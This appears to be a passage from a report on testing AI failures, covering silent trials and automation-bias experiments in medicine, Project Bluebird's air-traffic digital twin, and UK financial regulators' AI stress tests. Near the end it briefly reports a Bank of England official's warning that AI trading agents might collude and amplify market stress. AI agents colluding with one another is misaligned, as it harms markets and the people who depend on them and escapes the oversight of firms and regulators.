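A test on the stored scans could not have exposed this fault, because the scans held back for testing had the same format as the training scans. OpenAI's replay had a similar problem when the copy ran the model through different software from the live service. In Toronto, though, a live trial would have exposed the fault too. Within a few clinics, doctors would probably have stopped trusting a model that predicted surgery for every child.

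A less obvious failure can last much longer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI's effects on doctors, describes the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model before anybody had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors couldn't work out these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A silent trial at one of those hospitals could have produced the same figures before any doctor saw an alert.

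### What else a silent trial can measure

A silent trial can also show whether the necessary data arrive on time and how many alerts staff would receive. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used one to set up a system before it went live in Greater Manchester. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. For two months in 2024, the system silently analysed 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested.

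| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | All X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 chosen with clinicians' advice | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 that might need priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The middle column is based on X-rays of 1,282 patients from a cancer registry, because the two-month silent trial was too short to learn which patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues included only registry patients whose original report had mentioned an abnormality, so the figures don't show how often the system would catch a cancer that a person had overlooked. Assuming that 1% of the new X-rays showed cancer, they calculate that 99.95% of the patients left unflagged at the middle setting did not have a visible cancer. For comparison, a system that flagged nobody would score 99%. Some of the researchers work for the companies that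 supply the system.

The silent trial gave the hospitals a realistic estimate of how many X-rays each setting would move up the queue. It could not show whether radiologists would read those X-rays sooner, or how much longer other patients would wait. Similarly, *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial in a laboratory cannot directly show that an AI saves pathologists time.

It can also be hard to establish the right answer. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon and the family. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model and hospital staff extracted the same quality measures from patients' records. Nearly half of their disagreements came from mistakes by the staff, so a hospital that counted every disagreement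 as an AI error would have badly underrated the model.

Silent results are in one respect easier to interpret than live ones, because doctors don't see the warnings and so can't change the outcomes by acting on them. Suppose a silent model flags 100 patients and 40 of them become seriously ill (invented figures). Once doctors can see the flags, they treat flagged patients early and only 15 in 100 become seriously ill. The share of warnings that come true falls from 40% to 15%, although the model is the same and patients are better off. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a hospital could mistake this for a decline in the model. It could also make the opposite mistake and attribute a drop to early treatment when the cause is a fault.

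Hospitals have no formal guidelines for running these trials, although Project CANAIRI, an international group led by Melissa McCradden, is writing some. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found huge differences in how researchers conduct silent trials and what they measure. Some trials reported figures of no use to clinicians, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. Kwong and colleagues did more than many researchers, also timing the program (under a minute per prediction) and surveying 44 patients and families, of whom 68% supported the use of AI in their care.

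There is also little evidence from later stages. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies that evaluated medical AI after its development. Few monitored an AI in live use. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English, so hospitals and suppliers may know more than they have published.

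### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is undue reliance on a machine's advice. A silent trial cannot detect it because the doctors get no advice, and deliberately misleading doctors about real patients would be unethical. Experiments on automation bias therefore use prepared cases.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

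*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested clinicians using a real model and its own mistakes. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states and gave each nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They worked alone on the first three cases. In the other six, the model gave a score for each condition, and the researchers made sure the scores were misleading in three.

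The trial of language-model advice was smaller. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Other physicians then scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had received the flawed recommendations.

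| Task and participants | Compared with | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Respiratory failure, clinicians | No advice | 62% | 50% |
| Written cases, physicians in Pakistan | Correct advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

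The rows are not directly comparable. Part of the gap for mammograms comes from the benefit of correct advice, because nobody in that experiment rated a mammogram without advice. The last row averages six cases, only three of which had wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference between its two groups was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, wrong advice lowered performance by about 28 points on the other three.

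For respiratory failure, the clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for some of the fall. But the survey took only about 20 minutes, which is probably too short for tiredness to explain a drop of 12 points.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

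An AI can also mislead doctors by missing something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. A missed cancer would be especially hard to notice in a live exercise, because the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient.

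### Explanations, training and hiding the errors

Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier trial by Jabbour's group in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with pictures meant to explain it.

Citations may make doctors more likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong at first and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if the model gave a supporting citation and 34% if it did not. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one.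 The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but this did not prevent the harm. Sánchez points out that the training may still have reduced it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group for comparison. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group did so.

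Experience may help more. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. They did not design the study to compare these groups, so the difference is only suggestive.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. For about half the clinicians, the program replaced some scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The replaced scores were almost exactly the misleading ones. Developers usually evaluate this idea in a simulation that assumes doctors who get no prediction decide as if there were no AI. Under that assumption, accuracy would have returned to 62%. The clinicians reached 55%, which was not significantly different, but their errors did change significantly. They left 42% of the conditions that needed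 treatment untreated, compared with 31% when they worked alone.

It is not clear why. Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The simulation wrongly predicted how people would behave, and only a test with people could reveal the error. The same could happen in an outage exercise at the retailer. If the agent answers most questions but passes refunds to a colleague without comment, the colleague may treat them differently from refunds that no AI has handled.

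### Intensive-care doctors and a mannequin

In a more realistic setting, doctors rejected most of the bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses supposedly recommended by an AI, and these were unsafe for two of the six patients.

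The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse followed a script to try to change their minds about some of the unsafe doses, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

These doctors seem to have done much better than those in the other experiments, but that doesn't show that realism makes doctors safer. The unsafe doses were extreme. The doctors were under no time pressure, had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. Any of these conditions could have made the errors easier to reject. The most useful one for hospitals to copy seems to be asking doctors for their own decision first.

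The doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe doses. A failure exercise should count rejected good advice as well as caught errors, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### How the two designs fit together

Doctors see wrong advice far more often in tests that plant it than when they use a real model. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the model's mistake turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times.

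That is about 2 in 1,000 readings, a much less alarming result than those above. The pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they gave up at least 12 of those right answers, or about 31%, compared with 35% in the study of 46 physicians. They were apparently not much better at resisting wrong advice, but they received less of it, and most of it concerned samples they would have misjudged anyway. Researchers who plant errors in cases that doctors would otherwise get right will therefore overstate the harm.

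A silent trial can supply the missing figure, because it shows how often the AI is wrong about real patients and in which cases. An experiment then shows what those errors do to doctors. The two combine as

extra wrong decisions = number of decisions × share where the AI is wrong × fall in accuracy when it is wrong.

Suppose a hospital makes 2,000 AI-assisted decisions a month, and a silent trial finds that the AI is wrong in 3% of them. If wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy by 12 percentage points, as it did for respiratory failure, the hospital can expect about 7 extra wrong decisions a month. If a fault raises the AI's error rate to 30%, that number rises to about 72. These figures leave out the errors that correct advice prevents, which may outnumber those that wrong advice causes.

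The hospital can use the same two steps to rehearse a fault. It feeds images in the wrong format to the silent copy, or cuts off the laboratory results, and collects the wrong answers. It then shows these to doctors in prepared cases, mixed with correct answers. The doctors see errors that the fault produces, and no patient is at risk. The retailer could likewise collect wrong refund quotes from shadow traffic and give them to its support staff to check.

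The result is still an estimate, because the doctors know no patient will suffer if they are wrong. They may try less hard than they would on a ward, or check more carefully because they suspect a test. They may also become less watchful when errors are rare, and an experiment with 12 wrong suggestions in 40 would not show this.

### Colonoscopies after the AI arrives

People may also change over months of working with an AI, and neither a silent trial nor a one-hour experiment lasts long enough to show how. Sánchez found direct evidence of such changes in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. It looked at doctors who use a camera to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

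The researchers looked only at those unaided examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors, who were all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is much less certain that the AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods, including the season and the mix of patients. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for higher-risk patients, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients and still found a lower detection rate after the AI's arrival, but they could adjust only for what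 the centres had recorded. With only 19 doctors, an unusually poor three months for a few of them could also have affected the result.

Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill and looked less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's prompts. That might wear off after a week without them, but the study does not show how long the effect lasts. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to receive the AI three months later than others, and compare the two groups' unaided examinations over the same months.

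If the effect is real, the result of an outage exercise depends heavily on its timing. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, AI prompts raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic with those rates that switched off its AI in the first week would expect to fall back to about 40%. Some months later, if its doctors' unaided rate had dropped by a fifth, as in Poland, the same exercise would give about 32%. This combines results from different clinics, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that a clinic's performance before it had the AI may overstate how well it would cope without the AI.

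Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well doctors perform without AI, though nobody has yet shown that such audits make patients safer. The audits also carry a risk, since doctors working without the AI may miss growths that it would have found. A clinic could reduce that risk by using the examinations it already does without AI, or by testing doctors on recorded ones. The retailer could run an audit more easily, by sending one refund request in twenty to its support staff without the agent's suggested answer and checking every month whether they still know the policy.

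## A digital twin of British airspace: Project Bluebird

In air traffic control, as in medicine, a deliberate fault in the live service could kill people. Project Bluebird has built a digital twin of part of British airspace in which AI programs direct simulated aircraft. Its partners are NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control; the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI; and the University of Exeter. The university announced it as a £13.75 million project to develop the first AI to control a section of airspace in live trials. So far the project has reported AI control only of simulated aircraft.

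### From radar records to simulated flights

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe how the twin works. It covers the high-level airspace that controllers manage from the London Area Control Centre, which NATS divides into 32 sectors. The team has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. They include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather, controllers' instructions, and agreements between sectors on where and at what height each aircraft will cross. A typical run goes as follows:

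1. The team picks a date and time. The twin loads the sector boundaries and weather for that date and puts each aircraft where the radar recorded it.
2. The team chooses one or more sectors for the AI to control. Aircraft elsewhere keep following their recorded paths.
3. When an aircraft enters the AI's sector, the twin stops using the recording and calculates the rest of the flight.
4. The AI receives the aircraft's positions, their plans and a wind forecast, and issues an instruction, such as to descend to 30,000 feet. The wind that the aircraft will actually meet stays hidden.
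5. A simple program plays the pilot and carries out the instruction after a realistic delay.

The simulation is therefore closed-loop only inside the AI's sector. If the AI sends an aircraft into the next sector at the wrong height, the recorded aircraft there keep to their recorded paths.

The records also contain errors. For example, NATS's systems sometimes log "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft start down too early. The team uses the radar track to find when the pilot actually began to descend, and corrects the label.

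Bluebird's data moves only out of the control centre, so its twin lacks the two-way flow in the National Academies' definition of a digital twin. This is an advantage for a failure exercise because a simulated failure cannot reach real aircraft.

### Why one instruction can produce many paths

Two jets of the same type may descend quite differently after the same instruction, because their weights, winds, airlines and pilots differ. The industry's standard model, the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), ignores most of this and gives a single path for each type. It relies on an energy equation, which without its temperature correction is

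rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × share of the energy that goes into height.

In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the result is negative. Bluebird's model keeps the equation but lets the drag vary between flights:

drag at height h = average drag at h + a₁φ₁(h) + a₂φ₂(h) + …

Each φ is a curve describing one common way real flights depart from the average, and each a sets how strongly a particular flight departs in that way. The model treats airspeed in the same way, and for climbs it varies thrust instead of drag. The team estimated the distribution of the a values from recorded flights. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws a random set of values and solves the equation. Repeating this gives a spread of plausible paths, which *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) uses to work out which aircraft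 could get in each other's way.

### How closely the flights match

Pepper and colleagues tested the model on descents, the hardest phase to predict, by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Over one week in July 2019, the twin's most likely path had an average error of 566 feet per minute in the rate of descent, against 1,009 for BADA. The average errors in airspeed were 16.8 knots for the twin and 23.0 for BADA. The week falls within the three months that the training data came from, so the result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in other seasons.

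The twin is clearly better than BADA, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. A failure exercise therefore has to use the full range of predicted paths, not just the most likely one.

The team also compared the spread of times that real and simulated 737-800s took to finish descending. The share that had finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points, and the two sets of times were about 32 seconds apart on average. It is hard to say whether that is good enough, because Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set no pass mark for this comparison. They judge it by whether the distributions look similar and whether the model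 is improving.

Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case, a structured argument that lists each claim about the twin and the evidence needed to support it. In it, they compare the stored data with the real world, the twin's replay with the stored data, and the predicted paths with the replay. The later checks could therefore miss an error in the stored data. The case also covers the connection to the AI. They "do not yet claim" that the twin has been assured for its intended use.

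### Human judges

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two AI controllers on exams that NATS sets for new recruits. One, Hawk, follows rules based on interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes that meet safety limits. In each round, an AI controlled a fictional sector for three half-hour exams while an instructor watched and wrote reports. A separate assessor then decided the final grades.

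| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Agreements with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk failed on safety even though it kept aircraft the required distance apart. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart. Controllers have to give instructions that remain safe if a pilot responds slowly, the wind changes or no further instruction comes. A program that counted only breaches of the minimum distance would have given Hawk a perfect score, because it would not have measured the margin that protects aircraft when a controller falls behind.

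The human judgements were fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by AI and others by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and was about the same for AI and trainee runs.

In an earlier trial, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine *Aerospace America*, an AI controlled recorded traffic over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on its performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". Controllers also found faults in the twin, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

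Exams in the twin are less informative about an AI that also uses the twin to plan. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes one called Mallard, which tests its plans against variations in aircraft performance and conditions drawn from the twin's models. If those models make descents more regular than they really are, Mallard's plans and its exam will contain the same error, so Mallard will look safer than it is.

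### When the day is not normal

A digital twin can match ordinary traffic closely and still be badly wrong during a failure, because rare cases barely affect its average error. Claude's misrouted requests barely affected average test scores for the same reason. The team would have to measure the twin's error separately for abnormal periods, and there may be too few of those to measure it reliably.

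Even records of 20 million flights can contain too few examples of a rare event. If one flight in 50,000 lost radio contact (an invented figure), the records would contain 400 cases, or about 12 per sector, spread over many aircraft types and traffic conditions. Bluebird's team also aims to exclude emergency, military and police flights from its real-world data. Somebody currently has to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand, so they reflect what that person expects to happen. The records contain no failures of an AI controller, because no AI was in control.

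Part of the model should still hold when an instruction comes three minutes late, because the same energy equation applies to a heavy jet regardless of the delay. A retailer's digital twin has no comparable equation for how customers behave.

Human behaviour is the weak part of Bluebird's model too. A pilot who gets an odd instruction may question it, which ties up the radio while other aircraft wait. The twin's simulated pilot can delay or misunderstand an instruction, but the team has to choose how often. Neighbouring controllers might refuse more traffic or put aircraft in holding patterns, where they circle until the sector recovers. The recorded aircraft are neither turned away nor made to circle, and Keane and colleagues report that the twin does not yet support holding patterns.

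Human controllers can run the neighbouring sectors in the twin, which would replace some of these assumptions with real decisions. The team could also keep the records of a few real disruptions out of the model's development and test whether the twin reproduces them, though this would not test the twin on the failure of an AI.

Keane and colleagues also want the twin to warn the AI when live data fall outside the range the model covers. Such a warning should catch an unusual aircraft or extreme weather, but it could easily miss a controller who acts late, because every aircraft may still have an ordinary speed, height and route.

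### From recorded traffic to live traffic

The project's next step is a test on a form of shadow traffic. Karp and Iannotta describe a trial planned for 2026 in which an AI would receive real-time flight data and direct virtual aircraft in the twin. The team would compare the AI's performance with that of the human controllers handling the real aircraft.

In January 2026, Keane and colleagues reported that the project had gained access to a live data stream but was still developing the twin's ability to handle it. NATS's March 2026 announcement, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, does not mention the trial. As of December 2026, the project does not appear to have published any results from the trial, so it is unclear whether it has taken place. Outsiders can run their own tests on artificial sectors in *BluebirdATC*, the project's free public version of the twin.

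A live trial would expose the AI to problems that recorded traffic hides. Aircraft positions may arrive late or not at all, and the AI has to rely on a weather forecast that no one can correct afterwards. Keane and colleagues plan to add a warning for data that are too old. The warning matters for a failure exercise because an AI that receives old positions will give late instructions even if its own software works properly.

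The trial would still not test how people respond to the AI. Suppose the human controller turns an aircraft left, while the AI tells the aircraft's virtual copy to descend. The real and virtual flights then diverge, as the conversations did in the refund example. The twin can continue the AI's version, but only with a simulated pilot and with surrounding aircraft that are responding to the human controller's decisions. The trial also wouldn't test whether people notice the AI's errors and take over, because the AI controls nothing real.

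*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on Project Bluebird, describes a hypothetical later trial in which an AI advises a controller who makes every decision. The risks it describes include live data degrading without an obvious sign and controllers drifting into passively watching the AI. Such a trial could show how people supervise the AI in practice, but it would involve real aircraft.

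### An AI controller that is late

The exercise below is illustrative. Project Bluebird does not appear to have published a test in which anyone deliberately delayed an AI controller's instructions. The closest evidence involves a shortage of computing power. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, a trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one AI planned so that it could keep up with an exam in real time. As a result, the AI sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed.

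Suppose a program between the AI and the twin holds back every instruction. Two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height. They are 60 nautical miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute. The AI would normally tell one of them to descend now, and that aircraft has to be 1,000 feet lower before they are within 5 miles of each other. The time to spare is

(distance − 5 miles) ÷ closing speed − pilot's response time − time to descend 1,000 feet.

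If the pilot responds in 15 seconds and descends at 1,500 feet per minute, the instruction can safely be up to 220 − 15 − 40 = 165 seconds late. A two-minute delay is therefore safe, but a three-minute delay would leave the aircraft only 625 feet apart vertically when they come within 5 miles.

The twin can repeat this with many pilots and descents. A pilot who takes 30 seconds to respond and descends at 1,000 feet per minute reduces the spare time to 130 seconds, so a 150-second delay is safe in some runs but not in others. The twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 1,000 half-hour runs would take about ten hours. The team should also run the AI without the delay, on the same traffic and with the same random draws, to isolate the delay's effect.

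| Part of the exercise | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft after a given instruction | The twin calculates it |
| Extra flying time and missed exit heights in the AI's sector | The twin calculates them |
| Pilot's response | Records for ordinary delays, assumption for confusion or questions |
| Delay in neighbouring sectors | Assumption, unless people or a tested model control them |
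| When a supervisor notices and takes over | Assumption, unless a controller takes part |

The last row can determine the result, and the team could make almost any delay look harmless by choosing a fast enough takeover by the supervisor. If the supervisor gives the instruction 90 seconds after it was due, this pair of aircraft stays safely apart however long the AI's delay is. If the supervisor waits 200 seconds, the pair gets too close unless the AI's own instruction arrives first. The supervisor may well wait, because the late instructions look sensible and the hospital experiments found that people often follow a machine's bad advice.

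A better test would use the twin to calculate the deadline for taking over and then check whether real controllers meet it. They could supervise the AI on the twin's radar display, without knowing which sessions contain the fault, and take control of aircraft when they think it necessary. Even if all 30 controllers in a test acted in time, up to about one in ten controllers overall could still be too late, at 95% confidence. Like the doctors, controllers might be less watchful in daily work than in a test.

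## Financial regulators' choice between desk exercises, sandboxes and live tests

The exercises described so far test one organisation at a time. Banks and investment funds depend on each other for payments, loans and prices, so a failure at one firm can spread to others. No firm can rehearse that spread alone. A regulator can bring many firms together to rehearse it, but it cannot break a country's payment system as a test.

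### Attacks that use AI, and AI that fails

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England said it plans to include frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in a stress test of financial firms in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services.

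The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes earlier rounds of the test, which were desk exercises. In 2022, firms modelled a fault that corrupted the data in a retail payment system. In 2024, they modelled disruption to services that financial firms provide to one another, gave the Bank data, and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, and they can decline. The 2027 test will probably take a similar form.

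The G7 countries plan simpler "tabletop" drills, in which people talk through a scenario without touching any systems. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that their finance ministers have approved the drills.

These plans are mostly about criminals or hostile states using AI to attack banks. A bank's own AI can also fail without an attacker, for example by refusing good loan applications or holding back payments.

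| Exercise | What goes wrong | Does it cover a bank's own AI failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England stress test, 2027 | Cyber incidents and disruption linked to frontier AI | Not announced |
| UK authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Several incidents at once involving frontier AI | Not announced |
| G7 tabletop drills | AI cyberattacks on banks | Not announced |
| UK industry simulation, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Only if the AI depends on that provider |

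The emphasis on attacks is understandable. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat their customers, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents to the full survey had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

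An attack can still cause an AI failure. In a joint statement with the Bank and the Treasury, the FCA advises firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. Such a defence might mistake a large payroll run for theft and block it. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also warns that firms will have to fix software weaknesses much faster, which raises the risk that a rushed fix causes an outage. An exercise could include both problems without making the attack more severe.

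Some of the evidence about attacks also comes from substitutes for live systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models could break into simulated company networks that nobody was defending. The Bank warns that this does not prove the models can reliably break into a well-defended target.

### The FCA's sandbox and its live tests

Two FCA schemes let firms work with real AI systems. The Supercharged Sandbox opened in October 2025 for firms that are still exploring the technology. It gives them computing power from Nvidia, along with data and technical advice, so that they can experiment away from the market. AI Live Testing is for firms with a system that is ready to use with customers. In December 2025, the FCA named NatWest, Monzo and Santander among that scheme's first participants.

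The FCA proposed live testing because it thought many firms were stuck in what it called "proof-of-concept paralysis". They had prototypes that worked in trials but were reluctant to use them, partly because they did not know what the regulator would expect, which they would not have learned from more time in a sandbox.

The main safeguard in AI Live Testing is that the usual rules still apply, including the duty to avoid foreseeable harm to customers. FCA staff and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, also help participants decide how to evaluate and monitor their AI.

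In the sandbox, a lender with a faulty credit model could run it on 10,000 artificial applications and count how many it wrongly refused. The lender could not find out how many wrongly refused applicants would appeal and how many would borrow at a higher rate elsewhere. A live test could show this, but the model might wrongly refuse credit to real people.

Both schemes are meant to help firms adopt AI, and neither is a failure exercise. A lender that deliberately gave customers wrong decisions would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It could instead let the healthy model decide each application and, as in the hospital experiments, have staff check the degraded model's decisions.

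The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer-protection rules apply. The committee had a point, since a scheme with a handful of participants gives other firms little certainty. The Bank rejected the criticism. It told the committee that it was already running scenario analysis and simulations (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

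AI Live Testing can show how one bank's customers react to its AI, but even a perfect live test would not show what happens when the same AI fails at ten banks on the same morning.

### Why ten successful tests can add up to a failure

In a hypothetical example, ten banks use AI to approve payments, and each bank's AI fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail on the same day is about one in 40 million. If all ten banks rely on the same model and the failures come from that model, the chance is one in 100. Each bank would measure the same 1% in its own tests in either case, so it could not tell from them whether the banks were likely to fail together.

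The banks' fallbacks may also depend on each other. Suppose each of the ten banks sends 1,000 requests a minute to its AI and has arranged to switch to the same second supplier, which can handle another 3,000. Each bank can rehearse the switch successfully, even in its live service, because the other nine are still using the first supplier. But when the first supplier fails, all ten switch at once and send the second 10,000 requests a minute. If their software then retries, the overload could outlast the original failure, as in the retry storm described earlier.

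A regulator could find this problem with a spreadsheet, by asking each bank which supplier it would switch to and how many requests it would send, then adding up the answers. A desk exercise reveals more than a live test here because it includes every bank. But it relies on the banks knowing their own arrangements, and a bank may not know that two of its software suppliers rent the same model.

The AI suppliers would have to take part too, since only they know how much spare capacity they have and which customers they would serve first. For its stress tests, the Bank plans to invite companies it does not regulate as observers and advisers. The UK also has a legal regime for supervising suppliers critical to the financial system. But Bruce reports that the Treasury Committee criticised the government in April 2026 for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by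 the end of the year. A Treasury minister said the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, chair of the international Financial Stability Board, as urging firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at many firms at once or in technology they share.

Firms can also harm each other by trying to protect themselves. One of the main findings of the Bank's 2024 test was that firms needed to understand disconnection better. A bank that suspects a settlement system has been compromised may disconnect from it, which is prudent for that bank. But if many banks disconnect at once, payments stop even if the system was working.

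### When everyone sells at once

Even AI systems that work properly can cause trouble if many firms' systems react to the same news in the same way. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Her colleague Jonathan Hall has said that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

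Recent sales of gilts, which are UK government bonds, show why the speed of selling matters. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold so many in one week that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England had to intervene. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many over a month, roughly half the weekly pace, and the market kept working. The Bank also credits willing buyers and larger cash reserves for the better result in 2026, so the slower pace was not the only reason. But AI agents that all decided within minutes would leave less time for buyers to appear.

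A simple formula shows what a single fund's test would miss. Suppose that for every 1% fall in price, each fund's agent sells enough to push the price down by another s%. If n funds behave alike, an initial fall grows to

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − n × s).

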